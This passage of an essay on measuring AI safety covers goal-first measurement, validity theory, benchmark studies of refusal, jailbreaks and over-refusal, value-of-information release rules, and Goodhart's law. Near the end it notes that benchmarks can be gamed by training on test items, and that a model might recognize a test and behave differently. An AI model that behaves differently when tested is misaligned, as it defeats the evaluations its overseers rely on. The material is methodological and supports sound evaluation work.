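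GQM's developers were open to using existing data. In a 2005 talk, *Matching Software Measurements to Business Goals*, Basili recommended mapping goals onto existing data wherever possible, to get the most information for the least collection. In *Validation of an Approach for Improving Existing Measurement Frameworks*, Mendonça and Basili combined working from goals with working from data, for organizations that already collect many measures. *An Approach to Improve Existing Measurement Frameworks in Software Development Organizations* explains that the goal-first half identifies which existing measures are useful and whether they can meet the users' goals. The other half searches the data for useful information that its users didn't know was there. Basili and colleagues also wrote that there was no strict sequence for building their extended model, so a team could work from the top, the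 bottom or somewhere in the middle.

So a team may start with whatever data it has, provided that it then states the decision. The launch manager can go through her dashboard and keep only the numbers that could change her decision. She would keep the filter count because it helps estimate how many conversations to expect, and a large enough change in that estimate would reverse the decision. She would probably drop the refusal rate on a public benchmark, because a refusal may be the wrong response to a teenager in distress and it is hard to name a score that would persuade her to launch.

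There is also a good case for measuring piecemeal even when a team could plan everything in advance. Nobody knows enough at the start to write the right questions, and a small measurement now may improve the next one. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard also describes a cycle in which teams evaluate their measurements and use the findings to plan later ones. Piecemeal measurement works best when mistakes are easy to reverse, as when engineers are adjusting the wording of a reply. It is riskier for a launch to thousands of vulnerable users, because a team that sets its limit after seeing the result can nearly always find a limit that the result meets. Whether the team set its decision criterion before seeing the result matters much more than where the measure came from.

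### How goal-first measurement has worked in industry

Van Solingen and Berghout give the most detailed account of GQM in practice. They worked with Schlumberger's division for petrol-station systems, which had previously based its measurements on general quality standards. Staff had collected data that nobody used and lacked data they needed. After adopting GQM, one team studied how often its developers were interrupted. The team changed how it worked and communicated, interruptions fell significantly, and productivity rose measurably.

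Based on six measurement programs, they also estimated that a GQM program with one goal and a team of ten engineers took 512 person-hours over about a year, or 1,146 if the organization had never used GQM before. In organizations that had used it, about two-thirds of the time went on analyzing the data and discussing the results with the team. They advised against cutting those discussions, because the program would lose its benefits without them. They considered three goals the practical maximum. An AI developer could easily spend this much time on its decision to release a model, but not on every figure in a 200-page system card, so it would have to choose the few decisions that most need a measure.

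Van Solingen and Berghout were enthusiasts describing programs they had helped to run, and much of the other evidence has similar limits. *Implementing Software Metrics Programs*, a literature survey, found that most of the research came from practitioners who didn't use formal research methods. It also found that the research paid much less attention to the purpose of a program than to setting it up and collecting data.

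Measurement programs seem to fail often. Parkinson and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that 75% to 80% or more miss their objectives, whatever method they follow. That estimate is too rough to show whether GQM does better than the alternatives. Basili told an audience in 2007 that most organizations failed to put together a successful program. Misuse may account for some of the failures, since some reported applications of GQM are based on misinterpretations of it, according to Making of Software (2010), a practitioner's site.

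Parkinson and colleagues sent questionnaires to 72 people in a British software department of the insurer AXA, and 39 replied. Among the developers, 31% didn't know why earlier measurement programs had collected their data. Only 39% of developers thought they benefited from measurement, though 82% of managers thought developers did. One employee said that developers had recorded the wrong causes for problems to avoid blame. A measurement plan that starts from a goal can therefore still produce false data if the people supplying it think it will be used against them. The same could happen at an AI company that asked its engineers to classify their own safety incidents.

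Parkinson and colleagues then let developers and managers set the goals together. The group chose only two, one about the accuracy of cost estimates and one about the effect of quality checks. In interviews and a second questionnaire, the ten participants said they expected more accurate data as a result. This was one small project with experienced staff, and the researchers measured opinions rather than the accuracy of the data. When the launch manager writes her goal, the study is still a good reason to involve the clinicians who will grade the chatbot's replies.

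None of these studies compares teams that started from goals with similar teams that started from data, so they can't show that starting from goals causes better decisions. The case for that order rests mostly on logic, and the evidence is more useful for deciding how much effort to spend. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), a case study of an AI-assisted tool for analyzing software defects, used GQM "as an organizing structure rather than as a heavyweight measurement program," with one goal, three questions, and the measures and data sources for each. The launch manager could fit a plan of that size on a single page and would need to add only the limit.

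## Checking that a score measures what the decision needs

The launch manager's limit of 500 inadequate replies a month is useful only if her estimate is close to the number teenagers would actually receive. Youth counselors wrote the test conversations, and real teenagers may write differently. Clinicians graded the replies, and they may have failed some blunt ones that a teenager would have found helpful. If either problem is serious, she could follow her rule and still make the wrong decision.

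To look for such problems, she has to check a particular interpretation of the score. Her result, 24 inadequate replies in 2,000, is good evidence of how often the chatbot falls short of the clinicians' criteria when counselors write the messages. It is weaker evidence of how often the chatbot falls short with real teenagers, and weaker still for teenagers who write in another language. Whether the test is valid therefore depends on what someone wants to conclude from the result and how they plan to act on it.

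### Three accounts of validity

Most of the theory comes from psychology and education, where test scores help decide who gets a job or a place on a course. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defined validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on a score. He treated the traditional types of validity as sources of evidence for this single judgment, whereas testers had treated them as separate, any one of which might be enough.

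Messick described two main ways a score can be misleading. First, a test can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, which is the property it is supposed to measure. The chatbot test would be too narrow if every test conversation contained an explicit statement about self-harm, because many teenagers only hint at it. Second, scores can depend on something other than the construct. The chatbot might do well because counselors write in tidy sentences that are easy for it to interpret. Messick thought every test has both problems to some extent, so the launch manager needs to know how bad they are.

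Michael Kane treated validation as an argument with several steps. In the approach set out by Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, a tester states every claim that connects people's answers to the use of their scores, and then evaluates each claim. For the chatbot, the argument has four steps:

- **Scoring:** the clinicians' grades reflect how good each reply was.
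- **Generalization:** the failure rate in these 2,000 conversations is close to the rate in all the conversations that the counselors might have written.
- **Extrapolation:** the chatbot would fail about as often with real teenagers.
- **Decision:** launching below the limit and waiting above it is a good rule for the teenagers concerned.

The launch manager's 1.6% upper bound covers only generalization. Ten times as many test conversations would narrow the gap between the estimate and the bound, but they wouldn't show that teenagers write like counselors. The decision step is easy to forget. If teenagers who can't use this chatbot turn to a worse one, waiting could do harm even if the estimate is right.

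*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes the liquid expand. On this view, researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores instead of collecting correlations with other tests.

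*The end of construct validity* defends a similar view with the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. If validity depends on the strength of the evidence for a score's interpretation, then phlogiston measurements were valid until chemists refuted the theory. The paper calls this absurd, since there was never any phlogiston to measure. "Overall safety" may not exist as a single attribute either. A model may be good at refusing to help with weapons and bad at protecting private data.

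### Whether consequences count

Messick included the consequences of using a test in its validity, but he counted harm against validity only if it came from a flaw in the test, such as leaving out part of what the test was meant to measure. If a sound test revealed a real difference and people suffered because of what others did about it, he regarded that as a problem of social policy.

Shepard (2016) defends including important aspects of a test's use in the concept of validity. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" has covered two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a particular use is justified, which call for different methods. Borsboom (2016) adds that neither good measurement nor ethical justification can make up for a lack of the other.

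Suppose the clinicians count a reply as adequate whenever it includes a helpline number. The company publishes its failure rate, and rival companies train their chatbots to give a helpline number and end the conversation. Messick could trace the harm to a definition that left out part of a good reply, and count it against the test's validity. Cizek would evaluate what the score means separately from the harm caused by its use. Under either approach, someone has to investigate both the score's meaning and the harm.

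The company can check whether the grades are sound by having two clinicians grade the same replies, but to check whether the launch rule is sound, it has to learn what happens to teenagers. The danger is that a company will do only the first check and announce that its metric is valid.

### Bringing the theory to AI

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied these ideas to algorithmic fairness in 2021. As *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* recounts, they argued that many fairness harms come from a mismatch between a construct and the way people measure it. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to generative AI and described evaluating it as a social science measurement problem.

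Their framework has four levels. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) explains them using mathematical ability, which an engineer might measure to predict a product's accuracy and a cognitive scientist might measure to compare models with people. In the chatbot's case, the background concept is everything people might mean by responding well to a teenager at risk. The systematized concept is the definition the company chooses, which might require a reply to ask about immediate danger and keep the conversation going. The measurement instrument consists of the test conversations and the grading guide, and the measurements are the grades.

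The clinical advisers and the product team disagreed about the systematized concept, so more grading would not have settled their dispute over helplines. Wallach and colleagues argue that making such disputes explicit helps because people without technical training can then join in. A youth counselor who has little to say about the code that calculates a failure rate may still have a lot to say about what counts as a failure.

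*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks* (Chouldechova, Atalla and Barocas, 2024) recommends defining the context and the metric as carefully as the concept. The launch manager would need to specify which teenagers will use the chatbot, with which safeguards, and whether she cares about the failure rate or the number of failures a month.

Once the company has a definition, it can look for several kinds of evidence that the test fits it:

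- **Content evidence** concerns coverage. Clinicians could list the ways in which teenagers disclose a risk, including jokes and questions about "a friend," and check that the test includes them all.
- **Convergent evidence** comes from agreement between different tests of the same thing. If two benchmarks both measure whether models protect private data, they should rank the models in a similar order.
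- **Discriminant evidence** shows that a test doesn't merely measure something else. A bias score that rises and falls with reasoning ability may be a reasoning score.
- **Predictive evidence** comes from later behavior. The company could compare the 1.2% failure rate in its test with the rate that clinicians find in real conversations from the supervised trial.

### What benchmark designers report

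Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often the designers of language model benchmarks provide such evidence. (Their review shares the title *Measuring What Matters* with the one by Rismani and colleagues.) They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences down to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then recorded how each paper defined, sampled and scored what it measured.

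About 78% of the papers defined the property they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks for alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as people intend, often targeted contested properties such as "harmlessness." Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers claimed, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

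Availability affected the content of the tests too. About 12% of the benchmarks took their items only from datasets that were easy to obtain, and another 27% did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles larger ones. Similarly, a model's score on a safety benchmark that reuses old attack prompts could fail to predict how it handles current attacks if attackers have changed their methods.

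These figures describe what papers report, and a benchmark can be sound even if its designers never defended it. The review also left out tests that companies develop without publishing them at conferences. Two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

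### Safety scores that track general ability

In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything besides a model's general capability. The title means presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into a single score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It captured about 71% for the 26 chat models in the main analysis. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 100% would mean the same order and −100% the reverse.

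The correlation with general ability was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 82% for ETHICS, which tests whether they recognize moral considerations. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 82% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. But the correlation was between −28% and −43% on three sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It was −67% for resistance to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, so the more capable models tended to be worse. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability.

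A truthfulness benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still be valid, because more capable models may really be more truthful. Whether the correlation matters depends on the decision. A newspaper choosing a model to answer readers' questions can welcome a better TruthfulQA score whatever caused it. A foundation deciding whether to fund another year of a truthfulness project needs to know whether the score would have risen without the project, which the score alone can't show.

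The models in that study are now old, but a larger study has since found a similar pattern. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results were sensitive to formatting. Among the rest, rankings on some safety benchmarks, including those for ethics and bias, were more closely related to capability rankings than to rankings on benchmarks with the same safety label. The findings held when they separately analyzed models from before and after October 2024.

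A better score on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, may show only that a model reasons better. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

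Refusal didn't follow this pattern. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, as one would expect if some models are more cautious than others. OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, was much more closely related to other over-refusal benchmarks than to any capability group Desai and colleagues compared it with. So the 2024 finding still applies to some safety scores, but it isn't a reason to dismiss them all.

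### Tests that share a label

If two benchmarks measure the same property, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks often don't. Many pairs of refusal benchmarks, and many pairs of bias benchmarks, had correlations near or below zero.

Test format explained some of the disagreement. The rankings from a multiple-choice refusal benchmark were closer to those from other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those from refusal benchmarks with written answers. Across the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Desai and colleagues don't treat weak agreement as proof of bad design, because a word such as "bias" can cover several largely unrelated properties. But a buyer who sees only the label can't tell which property a benchmark measures.

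*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of the grading. It used five harm benchmarks, all based on AI companies' usage policies. Thirteen open models answered every prompt once, and each benchmark's grading method graded all the answers. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own method labeled about 97% of the answers unsafe, while the JailbreakBench method, which looks for specific harmful details, labeled about 12% unsafe.

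Both figures may be correct. A developer worried that a model will give useful instructions to criminals has reason to look for specific details. A children's publisher might not want the model to discuss the topic at all and would prefer a stricter method, but a method that fails nearly every answer can't help the publisher choose between models.

A model's unsafe rate typically had a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across grading methods and 9.9 across sets of prompts. But the rate varied more across grading methods for only eight of the 13 models, and the paper calls the comparison suggestive. One model adapted for finance moved across nine positions in the ranking depending on the combination of grading method and prompt set, which would matter to a bank comparing it with a close competitor.

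Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. A model's privacy ranking correlated more strongly, at 0.69, with its rankings for other harms on the same benchmark, so the choice of benchmark affected the privacy ranking more than how the models handled privacy. A hospital shouldn't choose a model based on one such privacy score, but one benchmark might be enough for a rough comparison on fraud.

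### Whether HarmBench measures one thing

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied Borsboom's first condition to a safety benchmark by testing whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain models' scores. They used data from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that averages several datasets into one number. On three of the four relevant datasets, models passed between 92% and 94% of the items on average, which left too little variation to analyze. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average was 67%.

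HarmBench's items include direct requests for harmful help, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. If one tendency explained all the results, a model's position on a single scale and the characteristics of each item should be enough to predict which items it passes. Stewart and colleagues tested this on 81 models and 398 items. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted statistical models to the rest, and used those to try to predict the hidden results.

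Three scales, one for each type of request, did better than any single scale in all five random splits of the data. The best version with one scale gave a typical probability of about 72% to what actually happened, compared with about 77% for the version with three. (These percentages are conversions of the paper's log-loss, a standard measure of prediction error.)

The copyright items, which make up a quarter of the test, stood out most. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorized it, rather than on whether it recognizes a harmful request. When they removed those items, using two scales instead of one still improved the predictions, but the typical probability rose by only about one percentage point. Someone who cares only about dangerous requests could therefore fix much of the problem by leaving the copyright items out.

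The single score can also distort comparisons between companies. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal, the two groups still differed on 13 individual items. When they matched the models on each type of request separately, only one difference remained. The comparison can't show which company's models are safer, because it covers only 21 models from one company and 11 from the other, and many of them are related. Two AI judges graded all the answers, and different judges might have produced a different pattern.

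### Valid scores that change nothing

Suppose a developer has a test of biological knowledge that passes every check above. Experts agree that it covers the right material, it gives results similar to those of other good tests, and it predicts how much a model helps people in a laboratory. But the developer has already decided to put its strongest biology safeguards on every new model, so no score would change what it does.

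On Messick's account, before using a test for a particular purpose, people need specific evidence that it is relevant to that purpose and that its benefits justify its costs. Borsboom's definition leaves those questions out, so a test can satisfy it and still be a waste of money. The biology test would become useful if the developer were willing to relax the safeguards for models that score below one threshold, or to delay the release of models that score above another.

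A score can improve a decision even when the evidence for what it measures is weak. The teams that Hardy and colleagues heard about could treat a sharp drop in a benchmark score as a warning without knowing exactly what the benchmark measured.

### Validation on a release schedule

One objection to these checks is that AI companies may release models every month, while validating a psychological test can take years. This is partly right, because writing a good definition is hard and nobody can see how a model behaves with customers before customers have used it. If developers had to complete every check for every number, they would either publish very few numbers or treat validation as a formality.

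But a developer can reuse much of the work, because it concerns the test rather than the model. When the chatbot company updates its chatbot, it can keep its definition of an adequate reply, but it has to check that the test still separates good versions from bad ones, that the new version wasn't trained on the test conversations, and that the graders can handle its style of reply. This last check matters most when the grader is another AI model. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* recommends checking automated judges repeatedly, because newer models may refuse in longer and more nuanced ways than the judges can handle.

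Some statistical checks are also quick to run. Stewart and colleagues say theirs are fast enough to run at any model release, provided someone publishes the result for each item. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on high-end chips, or less than half a day on a hundred of them, and they have released their data. A designer with a new benchmark can run some of the same models on it and compare the results with relatively little computing. AI may speed up the work on definitions too. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, built two tools that help turn a broad concept into something measurable, along with a worksheet for checking the result.

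For the slower checks, a developer should spend the most effort where a mistake would do the most damage. Messick accepted that testers must sometimes do without a form of evidence, as long as they can make a compelling case from what they have. Kane's method helps them decide what they can omit. In one example that Messick describes, Kane identified seven assumptions behind a test that placed students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Laying them out lets a tester study the doubtful ones first. The chatbot company might divide its effort like this:

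| Decision | If the score misleads | Evidence to get first |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two wordings of a reply in a test version | Engineers change it back | A quick read of the replies that failed |
| Start a small supervised trial | Staff can follow up on a few bad replies | Clinicians' review of what the test covers, and a check that they grade alike |
| Open the mode to all teenagers | Hundreds of teenagers a month may get bad replies | The same evidence, plus a comparison of the test with the trial |
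| Let anyone download the model | The company can't take it back | All of the above, plus an independent test and an attempt to remove the safeguards |

This approach wouldn't slow down most decisions. The company could try new wordings every day and reuse its main test for months. Only the last two rows require evidence that may take longer than a month to collect, and the company can release the model to fewer people while it waits. If it can't limit the release, as with a model that anyone can download, it should postpone it. Customers will sometimes wait for a model that turns out to be harmless, which is a good reason not to demand the same evidence for a change that engineers can undo in an afternoon.

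## Setting a decision rule and valuing a measurement

The launch manager and her clinical advisers agreed on a limit of 500 inadequate replies a month. In setting it, they implicitly compared the harm of keeping a possibly helpful service from teenagers for another month with the harm of exposing some of them to bad replies. If she launched whenever she expected fewer than 500 bad replies and waited whenever she expected more, she would be treating a month's delay as about as harmful as 500 bad replies. Her actual rule is more cautious because it uses the upper bound. Once the team writes down its estimates of these harms, other people can challenge them, and the team can work out whether a test is worth running.

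### When to delay

Suppose a developer has finished a model and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. It can release the model now, or hold it back for a month and add safeguards that would make even a dangerous model safe. The delay causes a loss of 5, counting missed sales and delayed benefits to users. Releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards causes a loss of 100. The units could be millions of dollars, or any other unit that fits both losses.

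Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, C the cost of delay and L the loss from releasing a dangerous model. Delay costs C whatever the model is like. Release costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss, the average over many such decisions, is pL. Delay is the better choice when pL is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C/L

Here C/L is 5/100, or 5%. The developer's 10% is higher, so it should delay, which loses 5, rather than release the model, which has an expected loss of 10.

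Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the use of this rule with weather forecasts to the early twentieth century. A road crew that spreads grit pays for it whether or not ice forms, while a crew that stays home suffers a larger loss, but only if ice forms. Studies that Richardson cites put the ratio of cost to loss at 0.125 for winter road gritting and between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchard owners. An orchard owner should therefore act on a much smaller chance of bad weather than a road crew should.

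For AI releases, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a slightly different rule, counting delay as a loss only if the model was safe. The developer would then release when 100p is at most 5(1 − p), which lowers the threshold from 5% to 4.8%. The two rules give nearly the same answer whenever a dangerous release does far more harm than a delay.

### What a test is worth

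The developer could also run a test before choosing. In his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory," Ronald Howard considered a construction company bidding for a contract and asked how much it should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid. The answer is the difference between its expected profit if it sees that bid before choosing its own and its expected profit if it doesn't. More generally, the value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from seeing a measurement before choosing, so it is zero if every possible result leads to the same choice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as the amount by which a signal could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally.

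Suppose the developer can run Test A or Test B. On Test A, 99% of safe models pass, but so do 97% of dangerous ones. On Test B, 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones pass.

If 100 of 1,000 models like this one are dangerous, 891 safe models and 97 dangerous ones would pass Test A. Of the models that pass, 9.8% would be dangerous, which is still above 5%, so the developer would delay. Of the 12 models that fail, three (25%) would be dangerous, so the developer would delay those too. Test A is worth nothing because it can't change what the developer does.

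On Test B, 810 safe models and 10 dangerous ones pass. Because 1.2% of the models that pass are dangerous, the developer would release them. Half of the 180 models that fail are dangerous, so the developer would delay all 180. The 10 dangerous releases cause a loss of 1,000 and the 180 delays a loss of 900, which averages 1.9 per model across the 1,000 models. Without a test, the developer would lose 5 per model, so Test B is worth 3.1 per model.

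| | No test | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | n/a | 99% | 90% |
| Dangerous models that pass | n/a | 97% | 10% |
| Probability of danger after a pass | n/a | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Probability of danger after a failure | n/a | 25% | 50% |
| Best choice | Delay | Delay either way | Release after a pass, delay after a failure |
| Expected loss | 5 | 5 | 1.9 |
| Value of the test | n/a | 0 | 3.1 |

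Test A would look better in an announcement, because 98.8% of models would pass it. Overall accuracy would barely separate the two tests, since Test A gives the right verdict on 89.4% of the 1,000 models and Test B on 90%, yet only Test B has any value. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it by influencing decisions, which is also true of pass rates.

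Test B is useful because safe and dangerous models get such different results. Kaur makes the same point about red teaming. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, its failure against a new model doesn't help show whether that model is safe. To learn how often dangerous models pass, a developer has to run the test on a model it knows is dangerous. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how their tests perform on them. An outsider who reads that a new model passed usually can't tell whether the test was more like A or B.

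A developer can also work backward from the threshold to find how accurate a test must be. *Application of GRADE* describes a panel writing guidelines on diagnosing cow's milk allergy. The panel asked its members how sure they would need to be to start treatment or to rule the allergy out, because the answers would affect how accurate a useful test had to be. For the developer, a pass can lower the probability of danger from 10% to below 5% only if dangerous models pass less than about 47% as often as safe ones. Test A clearly doesn't meet that requirement, and the developer could know this before paying for the test.

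The developer should run Test B only if its total cost, including the time it takes, is at most 3.1. If the test delays the release by three weeks and no other work can continue during that time, it costs about 3.75 and isn't worth running. Even a perfect test would be worth only 4.5, because the developer would still have to delay the one model in ten that is dangerous. The developer can therefore reject any test that costs more than that without checking its accuracy.

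A test's value also depends on what the decision-maker believed beforehand. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) explain how doctors use this idea, which they credit to Pauker and Kassirer. If a disease is unlikely enough, even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment, and if it is likely enough, even a negative result wouldn't justify withholding treatment. A test can help only if the starting probability is between those two thresholds. For Test B, the thresholds are about 0.6% and 32%, so a developer who thought its model 40% likely to be dangerous should add the safeguards without testing. For Test A, they are 1.7% and 5.1%, so it could occasionally help a developer who starts at 3%, though not by much.

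### Disputed losses and rough probabilities

These calculations need numbers that people often don't have or don't agree on. In a study in Rwanda that de Rooij and colleagues review, 28 health professionals said they would treat a patient for tuberculosis once its probability reached about 52%, on average. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and the treatment gave thresholds between 2.7% and 11.9%. The gap may exist because doctors consider harm from unnecessary treatment worse than harm from untreated disease. Someone has to decide whether they are right before using the formula, because it can't be used to answer that question.

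Estimates of AI risk are rougher still. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to express companies' cybersecurity thresholds as expected annual harm. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They use their own illustrative estimates for the number of attacks, their chance of success and the effect of different release conditions. They say the calculation should inform thresholds but doesn't determine whether to release a model.

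Rough estimates may still be good enough to choose a test. If the developer changes only L and keeps its other estimates, Test B can affect the decision for any L between 10 and about 410. Colleagues who disagree about whether the loss from a dangerous release would be 60 or 300 should still agree to run the test, release after a pass and delay after a failure. If L might be 1,000, their disagreement matters, because at that value the threshold falls to 0.5% and even a model that passes is too risky to release.

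A convincing test for a rare harm may be too big to run. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay. The regulator wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers at a certain rate or only half as often, and initially thinks the two equally likely. If the higher rate is 1%, the model would have to answer 915 independent prompts without one harmful answer to be approved. If it is 0.01%, the number rises to 92,097, far more than any of the eight test suites Kaur examined contains.

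The people who decide may also not be the ones who bear the losses. If the developer would bear only 30 of the 100 and the public the rest, a developer counting only its own losses would have a threshold of about 17%. At a 10% probability of danger, it would release the model without any test. A regulator counting everyone's losses would want a delay, and a better estimate of the probability would not settle the disagreement.

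When several parties have to decide, a developer can help by publishing more than a verdict. Richardson found that yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead were worthless to users whose ratio of cost to loss was below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could act at their own threshold. Similarly, a hospital that knew how often safe and dangerous models pass a test could combine those rates with its own estimate of the danger and its own losses to make a decision.

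### A version without numbers

A team can use the same reasoning without estimating any probabilities. Before testing, it writes down what it would do without the test and which results would change its mind. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators state which decisions their results inform and which outcomes would trigger which actions. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on thresholds while designing a test, so that nobody has to debate them during the evaluation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses a form that records the decision, who makes it, its purpose and whether a mistake could be reversed. The launch manager could combine these on half a page:

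- **Decision:** whether to open the new mode to all teenagers next month. The launch manager decides.
- **Without a test:** wait, because nobody knows how the chatbot handles a disclosure of self-harm.
- **Would change that:** clinicians find few inadequate replies, and none that encourages self-harm.
- **Would not change it:** a higher average user rating.
- **If the decision is wrong:** the company can close the mode within an hour, but it can't undo harm to a teenager.

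The team should replace "few" with a number if it can, but the form would expose a pointless test even with the vague word. If nobody can think of a plausible result that would change the second line, the company should cancel the test or find another use for it.

Data scientists disagree about how much of this to require. Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Netflix, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *From More to Better* that each metric should have a clear role in decisions. Some of them wanted teams to record hypotheses and intended mechanisms before every experiment. Others warned that compulsory forms produce false precision and careless answers from annoyed colleagues. The paper also distinguishes experiments run to learn from those run to decide on a launch, and mentions some at Netflix whose treatments won't launch whatever the result. A team can list learning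 as the purpose of a test, as long as it doesn't later present the result as the reason for a launch.

The team must also be able to carry out the decision rule it has written down. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, show mathematically that evaluating a deployed system has no value if repairs follow a fixed schedule regardless of the findings. They studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored recordings about every two weeks, but the company's records show no change to the agent's behavior in production between April 12 and July 16. A fault found in early May would have gone more than two months without a logged repair.

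### Goodhart's law

Deciding in advance how to act on a metric gives people a reason to manipulate it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target (*Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026).

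*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, who distinguish four ways this can happen. All four could affect the chatbot:

- **Regressional:** the company tests 20 versions and picks the one with the fewest failures. It is partly picking the luckiest version, which will probably do worse next time.
- **Extremal:** mentioning a helpline usually improves a reply, but a chatbot trained to mention one in every sentence is useless.
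- **Causal:** good replies tend to be long because they ask follow-up questions. Padding a bad reply makes it longer without making it better.
- **Adversarial:** engineers who want to launch train the chatbot on the test conversations.

Only the last involves anyone trying to beat the test, so honest staff are not a complete defense.

The damage can be worse than losing a useful test. Suppose developers learn to get dangerous models through Test B, so that 97% of them pass instead of 10%, while safe models still pass 90% of the time. If a decision-maker doesn't know this and keeps releasing every model that passes, her expected loss rises to about 10.2, twice what it would be if she ignored the test and always delayed. This is a serious objection to linking metrics to decisions, but unlinked metrics can be inflated too, because a company that publishes a score for publicity also has a reason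 to raise it.

One defense is to keep the test secret, as some companies already do. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access. Even then, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, developers who test repeatedly and adjust their models in response to the scores will gradually fit them to the benchmark without seeing the questions. It recommends refreshing benchmarks regularly as well as keeping a private set. Neither measure helps much if a model can recognize a test and behave differently.

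Another defense is to pair metrics so that gaming one worsens the other. A developer can lower its count of harmful answers by making the model refuse everything, but the over-refusal rate would then rise. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes several requirements that a system must meet separately, so that high accuracy can't make up for weak human control. But each extra requirement also stops some safe models. If a safe model has a 90% chance of meeting each of five independent requirements, it has only a 59% chance of meeting all five. A pair of metrics chosen to catch the most obvious way to cheat is probably better than a long list of requirements.

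A retirement date limits how long people can game a test, and it is useful even if nobody games it. For the AI interviewer, Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, unexplained drift made an old score uncertain enough to hide a change as large as the biggest they saw after an update. The estimate is imprecise and comes from one agent, so five weeks isn't a general rule. Under their model, when sampling error is small, an evaluation that costs four times as much should run half as often, and an evaluation of a system that drifts four times as fast should run twice as often.

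Retiring a test makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. The developer can reduce this problem by running the old and new tests side by side for one release. Keeping tests secret and retiring them seems most worthwhile for the few tests that can stop a release, because the incentive to cheat is greatest there. An engineer who uses a test only to find bugs gains little by cheating on it.

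### Fixed thresholds or judgment

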